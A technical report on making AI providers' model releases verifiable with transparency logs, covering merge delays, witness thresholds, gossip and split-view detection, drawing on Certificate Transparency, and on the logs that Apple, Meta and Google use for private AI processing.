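Random snapshots averaging one a day have a 22% chance of catching a six-hour change, against 25% for a daily snapshot at a secret fixed time, because random snapshots sometimes bunch together. But the provider gains nothing from planning around the schedule or from splitting a change into short pieces, because only the total number of hours counts. A provider that makes twelve separate six-hour changes has a 5% chance of escaping every snapshot. For a 95% chance of catching a single six-hour change, the log needs a random snapshot about every two hours on average.

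These figures all hold only if each snapshot accurately records what every server is running at that moment. If the provider can enter a false digest, the chance of catching the change is zero under any schedule. Random timing also requires that someone other than the provider choose the times, and that the provider have no time to switch back between learning of a snapshot and producing it.

### Signed promises and the merge delay

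The blog Educated Guesswork explains that if certificate authorities had to supply an inclusion proof with each certificate, they could not issue the certificate until the log published a new root. To spare them this wait, Certificate Transparency lets the log operator immediately return a signed promise to include the certificate within the merge delay.

The merge delay effectively replaces P in the concealment window. Laurie, Langley and Kasper state that, if the log works correctly, a wrongly issued certificate can be used for at most the merge delay before it is open to audit. For logs of the older design, Apple accepts a delay of up to 24 hours, the usual figure.

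That limit was ambiguous. *Maximum Merge Delay* (Joyce, 2018), a post to the mailing list on Chrome's log rules, describes an operator that promises inclusion at hour 0 and signs a root containing the certificate at 23:59, but doesn't publish the root until 47:58. If the rules covered only signing, they allowed this, so a 24-hour limit could permit a delay of almost 48 hours. In the example at the start of the section, the window would grow from about 49 hours to about 73. Joyce argued that the operator should have to publish the root within the delay. In the same discussion, Alex Cohn described an operator that publishes its roots on time but returns an error whenever a monitor asks for one particular entry, so the proofs verify but nobody can read the entry. An AI provider's merge delay should therefore run until outsiders can download both the checkpoint and the entries behind it.

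An operator can also sign a promise to add a certificate to the log and then never add it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) calls this an omission attack. Monitors read only the log, so they cannot tell that the certificate is missing. Detecting the attack requires comparing the promises that browsers receive with the log. Google does this for some of the certificates that Chrome users encounter, if the users have agreed to it. Treitz analysed the whole system with an automated prover and found that, without such auditing, the system can identify the culprits only if the log is honest.

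Most broken promises to include certificates have been accidents. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 serious failures of certificate logs between 2016 and 2025. In six of them the operator never included a certificate it had promised to include, and each of these failures ended the log. In five more the operator included certificates too late. Ayer blames six of the 23 failures on merging certificates only after promising to include them, and suspects the same cause in four others, because a log can accept certificates faster than it can merge them. For example, *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation* (2024), another mailing-list thread, reports that in October 2024 Google measured delays of about 13.5 hours on one log and expected it to exceed its limit again within days.

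Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority that runs its own logs, decided to abandon the older log design. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, gives two reasons. The databases behind the old logs were expensive, with annual cloud costs approaching seven figures. An operator that exceeds its merge delay can also lose the browsers' trust, which disrupts everyone who depends on the log. In the newer design, called a static log, outsiders download the tree as fixed files. The operator answers each submission only after merging the certificate, so it doesn't have to promise to merge it later. Valsorda (2024), in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, introduced software that merges submissions once a second. Submitters wait about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most.

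Once operators could merge this quickly, browser makers could require shorter merge times. In October 2024, *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2024) announced that Google's Chrome team would require static logs to merge within 10 seconds. Adit Sachde objected that this would raise costs for little benefit. Static logs store their entries in files of 256. A log that receives 15 certificates a second collects only 150 in 10 seconds, so it has to publish a partly filled file. Monitors download that file and later the full one, which doubles the number of requests and adds about 50% to the bandwidth. Because monitors rarely check a log more than once a minute, Sachde proposed a limit of 60 seconds.

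Chrome adopted the longer limit. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* limits the merge delay that static logs can specify to one minute, and Apple has the same rule. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) explains that a short limit allows certificates to be detected sooner. Asked why the limit was not zero, since static logs merge a certificate before responding to its submission, DeBlasio replied that copies of a new entry still take some time to reach everyone who wants to read it.

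The one-minute rule speeds up normal detection but does not yet shorten the worst case, because an attacker will choose slow logs as long as browsers accept them. DeBlasio's *Discussion* (November 2025) proposed dropping Chrome's requirement that every certificate carry a promise from at least one older log, but Chrome would still accept those logs. An AI provider that ran a fast log beside a slow one would have the same choice, unless its customers refused the slow one.

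During the debate over 10 seconds, DeBlasio also suggested capping the number of entries waiting for publication, which would limit how many are lost if a log suddenly fails. A cap would also limit how many entries an AI provider has yet to publish. If the provider publishes every hour or every 100,000 entries, whichever comes first, a log that receives 1,000 entries a second publishes every 100 seconds, and one that receives an entry a minute publishes hourly. *Split Tallies* (2026), on auditing a sorted set of data that an untrusted party maintains, proves a similar bound. With an audit every T operations, a false answer goes undetected for at most T more operations.

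Timestamps inside the entries help monitors check whether an operator publishes on time. In *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, Ayer (2026) reported entries whose timestamps showed that a log had merged them too late. The operator replied that it had never sent the submitters a promise. Ayer argued that the operator had confirmed the times by signing a root over the timestamped entries, and that monitors need this evidence to catch backdated entries. The "active from" field in the previous section's sample entry serves the same purpose. If a provider states that a model went live on Monday at 09:00 and the entry first appears in Wednesday's checkpoint, anyone can see that it was late. A provider could defeat this check by giving a false "active from" time, but a customer who had saved a signed answer from Monday could expose the false time.

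### Logging before use

Customers can remove the publication interval from the window for hiding a change by refusing to use any release that comes without an inclusion proof against a published checkpoint. Under this log-before-use rule, the provider logs the new model, waits for a checkpoint, and sends the proof with the release. The customer's software checks the proof before it sends any data.

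No change can then come into use before it is public, so the window shrinks to M + R. With hourly polling and a 24-hour response, it is 25 hours, whether the provider publishes every day or every minute. The publication interval now delays releases instead, which gives the provider its own reason to publish often. With daily checkpoints, it may have to wait a day to ship a new model or fix a dangerous one, unless it publishes an extra checkpoint.

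Treitz found that none of the major browsers examined checks certificate inclusion proofs itself, for reasons of privacy and efficiency. A browser that requested a proof from a log would reveal which site its user was visiting. AI customers can avoid this problem if the provider attaches the proof to the release. Valsorda describes the newer static certificate logs as a step towards this arrangement, because each response from them includes the certificate's position in the tree.

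The rule still lets a provider hide some things. A digest of secret weights doesn't show customers how the model has changed. The rule also covers only what the client checks, so if the client checks the weights digest but not the system prompt, the provider can change the prompt without logging it. An operator that uses Cohn's trick can give a client a valid proof for an entry that monitors cannot download, because the proof consists only of hashes. An operator can also build a separate log for one customer, which is why clients need witnesses. It can also go back to an old version whose proof still verifies.

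Applying the rule to usage events means logging every request before answering it. A wait of 0.7 seconds hardly matters to someone reading a chatbot's reply, but an agent that takes 500 actions in a row would spend almost six minutes waiting for the log.

### What frequent publication costs

Recording and hashing entries takes little time and storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, recording an action took a median of about 48 microseconds, including the hash chain and tree. Each record took 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain text log. After every hundredth action, the recorder closed a batch and prepared a signed blockchain transaction, which took about 30 milliseconds. These figures come mostly from artificial workloads. On 38 actions from real coding agents, the added time was only about 14 microseconds.

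Making sure that a record survives a crash costs much more. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes RuntimeGuard-AI, a program that checks each AI request against a policy and signs a receipt for the decision. If the program hands out the receipt while the record is still in the computer's memory, a power failure can destroy the record after the customer has received the answer. If it waits until the record is on the disk, everyone waits for the disk. Beshane measured both on a laptop-class processor with four threads:

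| When the program answers | Requests per second | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | about 1.7 million | 0.9 microseconds |
| Record in memory, signed receipt | 27,193 | 141.9 microseconds |
| Record on disk, signed receipt | about 242 | 16 milliseconds |

More threads did not help, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. A log with 1,000 events a second would need several such writers, or would have to write many records to disk at once. The receipt shows whether the record had reached the disk, so a customer can tell which guarantee applies. These results deserve some trust because Beshane published them to replace an earlier paper's performance claims, which the released code had not reproduced, but they come from one machine and one simple policy.

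*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' runs, takes the opposite approach and never makes the agent wait. Its designers consider signatures and trusted timestamps too slow to produce during the agent's work, so the agent's computer writes events to a local queue and another program signs them later. If the queue fills, the system drops events and marks the record as incomplete. Queued events are unsigned, so they add to the unpublished tail however often the provider publishes.

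Building a tree and signing its root takes little time. Beshane's program took 97 milliseconds to do both for 100,000 records. At that rate, the 60,000 records of a busy minute would take about 58 milliseconds, or 0.1% of the minute. The log's design affects publishing time more than signing does. *CATP* rechecks its whole chain each time it prepares a checkpoint, so with about 3 million entries this would take longer than a minute. Most transparency logs avoid this work by storing the tree's inner hashes.

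On a one-minute schedule, a witness signs 1,440 checkpoints a day for each log, instead of one on a daily schedule. Each checkpoint adds little data because consistency proofs are short. A witness that serves 1,000 such logs would have to sign about 17 checkpoints a second, which ordinary servers can manage. Staying online is harder. If customers refuse checkpoints without a countersignature, an hour-long outage at the witness delays a daily checkpoint only if one is due during that hour, but it delays 60 checkpoints on a one-minute schedule.

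Each anchoring of a root in a public blockchain incurs a fee. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation each anchor uses and calculated the fees for 100,000 events, at assumed prices and a rate of one event a second. They compared Ethereum's main chain with a cheaper chain built on top of it.

| Events per anchor | Longest wait for an anchor | Fees on the main chain | Fees on the cheaper chain |
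|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Each anchor costs about $6.89 on the main chain, no matter how many events it covers. Anchoring every minute would cost about $9,900 a day on the main chain and $3.30 a day on the cheaper chain. But many of the cheaper chains depend on a single operator to order transactions, and an outage there leaves the latest events unanchored until the chain recovers. The provider may also delay an anchor on purpose, so somebody has to watch for late ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system cannot detect when a provider leaves an event out of a batch before closing it.

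Frequent checkpoints also reveal more about the provider's business. Each one includes a time and the total number of entries, so anyone can calculate how many entries were added between two checkpoints. If a log of usage events had one-minute checkpoints, a competitor could chart the provider's traffic through the day. In a log of releases, salts do not hide the time of a change, and several new safety settings at three in the morning suggest an incident. With daily checkpoints, outsiders see only the day's total.

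A provider can publish often and still hide its traffic volume by putting each minute's events into a separate tree and logging only that tree's root. The log then grows by one entry a minute however busy the service is, provided that empty minutes also get an entry. Closing a batch after a fixed number of events would not work as well, because the time between batches would reveal the traffic. A customer needs two inclusion proofs, one for the event in its minute's tree and one for that tree's root in the log. The length of the first proof still lets the customer estimate that minute's traffic to within about a factor of two, unless the provider pads the tree with dummy events.

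## Detecting a provider that shows different logs to different people

Frequent checkpoints protect a customer only if they belong to the log that everyone else sees. A provider that runs its own log can equivocate, or present a split view, by keeping two versions, publishing both on time and showing each to different people.

In this example, the provider starts with the four-entry log from the first section, whose root is R4. On Monday it releases model A to every customer except a clinic, which gets the cheaper model B. The provider adds model A's entry, E5, to the public log and model B's entry, E5*, to a copy that only the clinic receives.

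```
Public log:     L5  = H(0 ‖ E5)      R5  = H(1 ‖ R4 ‖ L5)
Clinic's log:   L5* = H(0 ‖ E5*)     R5* = H(1 ‖ R4 ‖ L5*)
```

The clinic's software finds a genuine signature on R5*. The inclusion proof for model B is a single hash, R4, which combines with L5* to give R5*. The consistency proof from four entries to five is also a single hash, L5*, which combines with R4 to give R5*. If the server can attest to the model it has loaded, it correctly reports model B. Everyone else's software runs the same checks against R5, and those pass too. Monitors read the public log and find nothing wrong, because model B isn't in it.

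Comparing R5 with R5* reveals the contradiction. The provider signed both for a log of size five, so the pair is enough to convince a third party. If two observers hold checkpoints of different sizes, they need a consistency proof between them. The provider cannot produce one if the logs conflict, but a lack of response doesn't prove misconduct, because the server may just be broken. A monitor that has stored every entry in the public log can check without the provider's help, by computing the root that the log had at any size and comparing it with the clinic's checkpoint.

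Two conflicting checkpoints prove that the log split, but not why. Four of the 23 serious failures that Ayer counted among certificate logs were inconsistent roots, and each one ended the log. Transparency.dev, in its summary of Ayer's talk, attributes the failures of certificate logs to innocent operating mistakes, and an AI provider caught with two roots could offer the same excuse. The checkpoints also don't show what the hidden log contained. Treitz found that when clients share only checkpoints, a monitor can correctly blame the log but cannot tell whether anyone used a false certificate. The clinic should therefore keep the entry for model B and its inclusion proof as well as the checkpoint.

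### Gossip among customers

In gossip, clients share the checkpoints they have received. Each recipient compares them with its own, asks for a consistency proof if the sizes differ, and raises an alarm if the checkpoints are inconsistent.

Suppose a fraction q of clients sees the second log. In a random pair, the chance that the first client is on the second log and the other is on the public one is q(1 − q). The reverse is equally likely, so one comparison exposes the split with probability 2q(1 − q). After m independent comparisons,

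```
P(detection) = 1 − (1 − 2q(1−q))^m
```

| Share of clients on the second log | Chance of detection in 100 comparisons | Comparisons for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | about 150 |
| 0.1% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| One in a million | 0.02% | about 1.5 million |

So gossip is likely to catch a provider that deceives many customers, but unlikely to catch one that deceives a single customer. If the clinic is one client in a million, a hundred comparisons between random pairs of clients would miss the split 4,999 times in 5,000.

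The formula assumes that nobody knows who the target is. If the clinic compares its own checkpoint with any outsider's, it will almost certainly find the conflict on the first try. A customer that fears it is a target therefore gains more from comparing its own checkpoint once than from many comparisons between other parties.

People also don't compare logs at random. If the provider shows the second log to a whole country, most people there will compare logs with others who see the same one. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) proposes that browsers and web servers exchange what they have seen. One user who travels abroad and connects to a participating server can then expose the split, but only if enough clients and servers take part. An alert may also lack hard evidence, for instance if it reports that a log did not respond. In that case,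 each participant checks the claim for itself before passing the alert on with more weight.

The main obstacle has been getting clients to communicate with each other. Treitz explains that browsers have no standard way to contact each other, and that home routers and firewalls block most attempts. An older scheme relayed checkpoints through web servers in a header that is now obsolete. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, noted that hardly anyone had deployed a gossip protocol. Businesses that call an AI model from their own servers can share checkpoints more easily because each can post its own on a web page, though somebody still has to read those pages.

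Network equipment could do the comparing instead. In *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018), devices inside a network collect the checkpoints that pass through and send them to separate programs, which request consistency proofs from the log. The log operator cannot tell these programs apart, so it cannot keep giving each one the version that matches its checkpoints. This protects all clients behind a device without requiring them to do anything. However, the devices can read only unencrypted checkpoints, and a checkpoint sent with an AI model's answer would normally be encrypted. The provider would have to publish it separately without encryption.

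### Witnesses and thresholds

Witnesses avoid the problem of clients finding each other, because every client relies on the same small group. The procedure is short:

1. The log operator signs a new checkpoint and sends it to each witness, with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that witness signed.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof.
3. If both are valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint and signs it, with the time.
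4. The operator attaches the witnesses' signatures to the checkpoint.
5. The client accepts the checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed.

In the version that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested, clients collect the signatures themselves, and the witnesses never need to contact each other. A witness doesn't read the entries and may store only one checkpoint per log, so running one takes few resources. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, a witness's signature means that, at the stated time, the largest consistent tree the witness had seen for the log had the root in the checkpoint. The signature doesn't cover anything the operator writes in the checkpoint's optional extra lines. If a provider put the digest of its current model there instead of in the log, the witnesses' signatures would not assure customers that everyone saw the same digest.

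Suppose there are n witnesses and clients require k signatures. To deceive the clinic, the provider needs k signatures on R5 and another k on R5*. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2k − n of them must sign both. An honest witness never signs both, because no consistency proof links the two checkpoints. The provider therefore needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses.

If 7 of 10 witnesses must sign, any two groups of signers share at least 14 − 10 = 4 witnesses, so three dishonest witnesses are not enough to split the log. A threshold of 5 out of 10 gives no protection, because five honest witnesses could sign one log while the other five sign a conflicting one, without any of them doing anything wrong.

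The price is availability. The table assumes that each witness is online 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split | Witnesses that can be offline | Chance that enough are online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 5 | over 99.9% |
| 6 of 10 | 2 | 4 | 99.8% |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 | 98.7% |
| 8 of 10 | 6 | 2 | 93.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 0 | 34.9% |

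A log that publishes every minute under the 7-of-10 rule would fail to collect enough signatures on the first attempt about 18 times a day, which is tolerable if it can try again. But if three of the ten witnesses are dishonest and refuse to sign, all seven others have to be online, and at 90% uptime the chance of collecting enough signatures falls to 48%. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove more generally that a system tolerating just under a third of its witnesses being dishonest can be sure of progress only if the honest ones are always online. They consider that unrealistic, and their experiments assume fewer dishonest witnesses.

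### Counting organisations instead of keys

The arithmetic holds only if the witnesses are independent of one another and of the provider. Valsorda's *building a transparent keyserver* describes a public directory of encryption keys that requires signatures from two of three witnesses, which belong to Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys. Any two pairs of witnesses share at least 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 member, so one dishonest witness is enough to get two conflicting logs signed. Geomys, which is Valsorda's company, also runs the log, so it is not independent. It could sign two conflicting logs itself and get Google's signature on one and Mullvad's on the other, without misconduct by Google or Mullvad.

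The keyserver is a demonstration that uses testing witnesses, and Geomys has no obvious reason to do this. But an AI provider that copied the rule could do the same to its customers. Leaving the provider's own witness out of the count and requiring both of the others would fix this.

A similar problem arises when one organisation runs several witnesses. Google's team built a small device called the ArmoredWitness, and Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians around the world held 15 of them. The article acknowledges that all 15 depend on that one team's reputation. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, suggested requiring signatures from 8 of Google's 15 witness locations. Any two groups of 8 would share at least one location, but because one team runs them all, the rule protects customers more against outages and local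 tampering than against that team.

Sigsum has since added a built-in rule for production use, which relies on three witnesses run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness that all three companies have the same parent. The protocol *AIREP* accepts a witness as independent only if its identity and key differ from those of the party that produced the record, and if the verifier's own policy accepts it as independent. Different keys alone are not enough, because one party can hold many.

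### The public witness networks

Until recently, an operator had to recruit its own witnesses. Now it can ask the Witness Network, a public project, to add its log to an open list, and participating witnesses pick up the log automatically. Valsorda got the keyserver witnessed through the network at no charge, and the signatures added less than a second to each checkpoint.

Most of these witnesses are not yet ready to support a commercial service. Google's team says on Transparency.dev that it may reset or withdraw its development witness without notice and that it runs its staging witness on a best-effort basis. It was still preparing a production witness in 2026, and it invites operators that need a service guarantee to get in touch. IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, offers a testing and a staging witness but has no launch date for its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli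 Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs and says that its uptime monitoring does not page anyone.

A witness that loses its stored checkpoint is worse than one that goes offline, because it has nothing to compare the next checkpoint with and will accept whichever log reaches it first. If customers refuse checkpoints without countersignatures, an AI provider would probably need to pay several organisations to run witnesses properly, and customers would then want to know who was paying the witnesses.

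### One appointed auditor

A provider can also name a single outside organisation to check its log. WhatsApp uses Cloudflare to check its directory of users' encryption keys, where a false key would let an attacker read messages meant for someone else. *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* (Meunier and Galicer) explains that WhatsApp collects changes to the directory into numbered versions called epochs. For each epoch, WhatsApp sends Cloudflare the number, the previous root and the new root.

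Cloudflare then checks that the epochs are consecutive and that the new root is unique, and signs the epoch with a timestamp. This takes little computing and happens immediately. Later, a separate program downloads the changes, rebuilds the affected parts of the tree and checks that WhatsApp has only added to it. After a month, Cloudflare clears the state it uses to guarantee uniqueness, because new epochs are expected at regular intervals. Anyone can look up the results on a website or check an epoch with a command-line tool.

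Signing the root first and verifying the change later keeps the signature fast, but the signature by itself shows only that Cloudflare has seen this root, and no other, for this epoch. The later verification shows whether the change behind the root was legitimate. An AI customer who relied on such an auditor would need to check both the signature and the later result.

An auditor of this kind can do more than a witness because it inspects how the directory changed, but it is also harder to replace. According to slides from a 2024 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, an audit is tied to one log's protocol and can be costly, while one witness can serve many logs (IETF, 2024). In the terms used above, an appointed auditor is a threshold of one out of one. If it colludes or someone steals its key, the provider can show different logs to different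 people, and if it goes offline, new checkpoints are delayed.

An auditor may also do nothing. Treitz considers an auditor that receives evidence and "sleeps on it". Outsiders cannot tell this auditor from one that never received the evidence. Treitz tests a remedy in which the auditor gives each client a signed receipt, so the client can later prove what the auditor received. Nobody has published this as a full proposal, but Cloudflare's signed timestamps already do something similar for roots.

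A single auditor has one clear advantage over random gossip because the target itself can report to it. Google is such an auditor for the certificates that consenting Chrome users report. According to Treitz, if clients report each certificate with probability p, an attacker who uses n false certificates on them is detected with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, regardless of how many other users there are. Suppose the clinic forwards a random 1% of the checkpoints it receives to an auditor. If the provider shows it the second log on 300 requests, the chance of catching the split is 95%, even if the clinic is one customer in a million. If the provider does so only once, the chance is 1%. Checkpoints are small and reveal far less than certificates, so an AI customer could forward all of them.

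### Anchoring roots in a public record

The fourth method is to anchor the roots in a record that everyone can see. Timestamping services have long printed hashes in newspapers for this purpose, and a public blockchain can also be used. The provider posts its root and the log's size at set times. A client that receives a checkpoint between postings waits for the next posted root and asks for a consistency proof from its checkpoint to that root. The provider cannot produce this proof for the clinic in the example.

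A provider that has posted one root can still post a conflicting one, for example from a second blockchain account that it points the clinic to. Clients need to know in advance which account to use, and a monitor has to check that only one sequence of roots appears there. Clients also need to read the blockchain without relying on the provider's app, which could return any root the provider chooses.

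*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a log of updates to the Debian operating system whose operator submits each new root as an entry in a log run by someone else. The second operator only has to accept entries as usual. To show two histories, the first operator would have to either log both roots, where monitors can find them, or get the second operator to show conflicting versions of its log as well.

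How often a provider can anchor a root depends on the anchor. A daily newspaper allows one root a day. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes on average, so a root may take that long to appear, and careful readers wait for several more blocks in case the chain reorganises. Fees also limit the frequency. At the previous section's prices, hourly anchoring on Ethereum's main chain would cost about $165 a day. Anchoring in another organisation's log can be much faster, since many logs now accept entries within seconds.

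### How the schedule changes the comparison

If the provider publishes one root a day, two people who follow the log can easily check that they have the same one by reading its few dozen characters to each other over the telephone. But the unpublished end of the log can then hold a whole day's entries.

Publishing a root every second keeps the tail short but produces 86,400 roots a day. Two customers will rarely hold the same one, so they need a consistency proof for almost every comparison, and they usually have to get it from the provider they are checking. A log can also publish a new root before the last one has reached enough witnesses. In simulations by Meiklejohn and colleagues, with a delay of 0.1 seconds on every message, a checkpoint reached enough witnesses in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in two of three settings. In the third, where a quarter of the witnesses were dishonest and the others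 were online 90% of the time, it took 3.1 seconds. A log that signed a checkpoint every second would then have several waiting at once.

Shared witnesses have even less capacity per log. IPng's staging witness accepts 100 requests a second, and one of its lists appears, from its name, to be meant for 40,000 logs. If that list were full and every log took an equal share, each could get a signature only once every 400 seconds. At the rate IPng Networks reports from its load test, 600 requests a second with 50,000 logs, each log could get one about every 83 seconds. Valsorda limits the load by signing at most one checkpoint a second when there are new entries, and one a day when there are none.

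*mhutchinson's Checkpoint Distributor*, a public collection of countersigned checkpoints, stores a separate file for each number of signatures. The file with one signature is the freshest. Files with more signatures are older, but more witnesses have checked them.

In a two-level schedule, the provider publishes quick checkpoints with a few signatures for customers and, at longer intervals, slow ones with many signatures for monitors. Valsorda gives the example of clients that require signatures from 3 of 10 witnesses. This rule alone gives no protection against a split, because 2 × 3 − 10 is negative and the provider can find two groups of three with no witness in common. Valsorda proposes giving monitors, from time to time, a checkpoint with at least 8 of the 10 signatures. Three signatures on the clinic's log and eight on the public log make eleven, so at least one witness must have signed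 both.

Suppose the quick checkpoints come every minute and the slow ones at midnight. At 10:00 the provider shows the clinic a second log, and three honest witnesses sign it. Those three can no longer sign the public log, but the other seven can, so it still gets its quick checkpoints and other customers notice nothing. At midnight the slow checkpoint needs eight signatures, and the provider can get only seven. Monitors have to treat the missing checkpoint as an alarm, although it would also be missing if three witnesses had power cuts.

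This arrangement catches a split only if no witness cheats, because the overlap is exactly one witness. Requiring ten signatures at midnight would raise the overlap to three but let a single outage block the checkpoint. Monitors can read ordinary entries within a minute, but they learn of a split only at midnight, so P in the concealment-window formula is the slow interval for splits. Anchoring fits the slow level, where one root a day costs little and an hour's wait does no harm.

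Regular slow checkpoints also help against a provider that hides new entries from a monitor by leaving it on an old checkpoint, without splitting the log. Every proof still verifies in that case. Valsorda first left a check for this out of the keyserver's monitoring tool but later added one, which uses the timestamps on the witnesses' signatures. If the provider promises at least one checkpoint a day and a monitor's newest signature is two days old, something is wrong.

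### Splits that last an hour

A provider may want to deceive the clinic for only an hour. At 10:00 it sends the clinic R5*, and at 11:00 it goes back to the public log, which by then has six entries and the root R6. The outcome depends on which checkpoint the clinic has kept.

| The clinic's saved checkpoint at 11:00 | Proof it asks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R5*, from the second log | From R5* to R6 | No valid proof exists |
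| R4, from before the split | From R4 to R6 | The proof verifies |
| None | None | The clinic accepts R6 |

Once a provider has shown a client a second log, it must keep showing that client the second log, with a forged version of every later release, or risk exposure at the next update. Only a client that remembers R5* would notice a switch back, so Hof and Carle have each client store the signed root of the largest tree it has seen and use it for every later consistency proof.

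Much AI software does not save a checkpoint by default. Companies often call a model from short-lived programs that start for one request and lose whatever was in memory when they exit. An app loses its saved checkpoint when the user reinstalls it. These clients would not detect a switch from the public log to the second one and back unless they save the checkpoint to shared storage that outlives them. Witness signatures help because a client with no saved checkpoint can rely on the ones the witnesses have stored.

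AI customers usually send an account key with every request, so the provider knows who is asking and can choose when to show a different version of the log. Even without a key, Treitz points out, a log's operator can distinguish a client that requests one inclusion proof from a monitor that downloads every entry, and give them different answers. This would be harder if monitors first requested proofs the way ordinary clients do. Customers can also fetch checkpoints from a third party, such as the distributor, so that the provider cannot see who is asking.

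None of these methods detects a provider that deceives one customer without splitting the log. Hof and Carle call this the hidden version attack. The provider logs model B at 09:00 and gives it to the clinic, then logs model A at 09:01 and gives it to everyone else. All witnesses sign the same log, and everybody can see the entry for model B, but almost nobody runs model B or has a reason to examine it. Hof and Carle suggest releasing only at fixed times, or having monitors raise an alert whenever one release follows another too quickly. An AI provider that adopted fixed times would need an exception for urgent safety fixes, and monitors would have to examine releases made under that exception most closely.

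## Transparency logs in use at Apple, Meta and Google

Apple, Meta and Google already apply a form of the log-before-use rule to some of their AI features. Phones cannot run the largest models, so a feature such as summarising unread messages may have to send private text to the company's servers. To keep its own staff from reading the text, each company processes it inside secure hardware, has the server attest to the software it has loaded, and records digests of that software in a log. The companies built these logs to protect users' data rather than to tell customers which version of a model answered them, although Meta's log can partly do that.

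### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a user's device. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to record the measurements (digests) of all code running on these servers in an append-only log, which it runs itself. A user's device sends data only to a server that can attest to running software on this public list. If a rogue employee installed a modified build, devices would refuse to use it. If the employee also managed to log the build, anyone could see the new entry.

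The device does not check every machine that handles a request. The servers validate each other's attestations on the device's behalf, according to the contents page of Apple's security guide as recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. The guide also has an appendix on the protocol for communicating with the log.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac list the releases in the log, check the log's consistency, download the programs behind each release and run them in a virtual machine. The tools use demonstration models, so researchers can test how the software handles a request but not how Apple's production model would answer it. Apple has also released the source code of the program that enforces the log check on the user's device. It pays up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested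 code on the servers.

The log gives outsiders the digest of a release before devices use it, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind the digest. Until then, outsiders can tell only that something has changed. With hourly polling and a 24-hour response, as in the earlier examples, up to 91 days could pass before an outsider acts on the contents of a bad release. If Apple published the software before devices used it, the maximum would be 25 hours. Both figures exclude the time needed to find the fault, which could be far longer.

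The digest still commits Apple to one program before the code is published, but a release could leak requests for a month and then be out of service for two more before anyone outside Apple could read the code. If Apple published the code immediately, though, an attacker might compare the new release with the old one and find a flaw that it fixes while other products still have that flaw.

A consistency check would not reveal a second log that Apple showed only to iPhones, and Apple mentions no outside witnesses in its description of the tools. Apple (2026) also publishes a SOC 3 report, a standard report on a company's internal controls, for the system that provisions these servers. It covers the year to April 2026. Such a report can give some assurance about procedures, but it doesn't let outsiders check a particular release.

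### Apple's software on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some of this service in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes machines that use NVIDIA graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices trust only software Apple has approved. But another company now supplies and houses the hardware, and nobody can tell from a software log whether someone tampered with a machine before it reached the data centre.

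Apple therefore also maintains an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. If someone slipped an extra machine into the fleet, it would be missing from the ledger. A machine that a supplier had already altered would be listed like any other, so the ledger would only help trace it afterwards. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation to rest on at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's keys is not enough to forge an attestation.

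Confidential computing, which means processing data inside such secure hardware, usually treats the host machine's software as untrusted and relies on the hardware to keep that software away from the data. In addition to this hardware protection, Apple applies its transparency rule to everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Google and Apple built an open-source host system for this purpose, which outsiders can inspect.

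Apple promised to publish all the binaries (compiled programs) and, through its bounty programme, to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. It also said the service would phase in its full set of protections during the summer preview, so early requests may have had less protection. Apple did not say in the announcement who may read the hardware ledger or how soon a new machine must appear in it.

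### Meta's Private Processing

Meta's system handles AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries and writing suggestions, on servers with AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a Meta white paper last revised on October 20, 2026, describes the log. Cloudflare runs it, and Meta submits digests of "artifacts", its term for anything it loads onto the servers.

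The white paper names five types of artifact. Researchers may inspect the "auditable" types, while Meta keeps the "private" ones to itself. Each artifact belongs to one of twelve namespaces, which are separate lists within the log, so Meta can release components independently and researchers can follow the components that interest them. The white paper lists types and namespaces separately, and this table matches them by name.

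| Type | Namespaces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Binaries | Base system image and application container for the orchestrator, which receives requests, and the same two for the predictor, which runs the model | Auditable |
| Revocation lists | Revocation list | Auditable |
| Authorised host identities | Certificates of the servers' processors | Auditable |
| Models | Language model | Private |
| System prompts | Prompts | Private |
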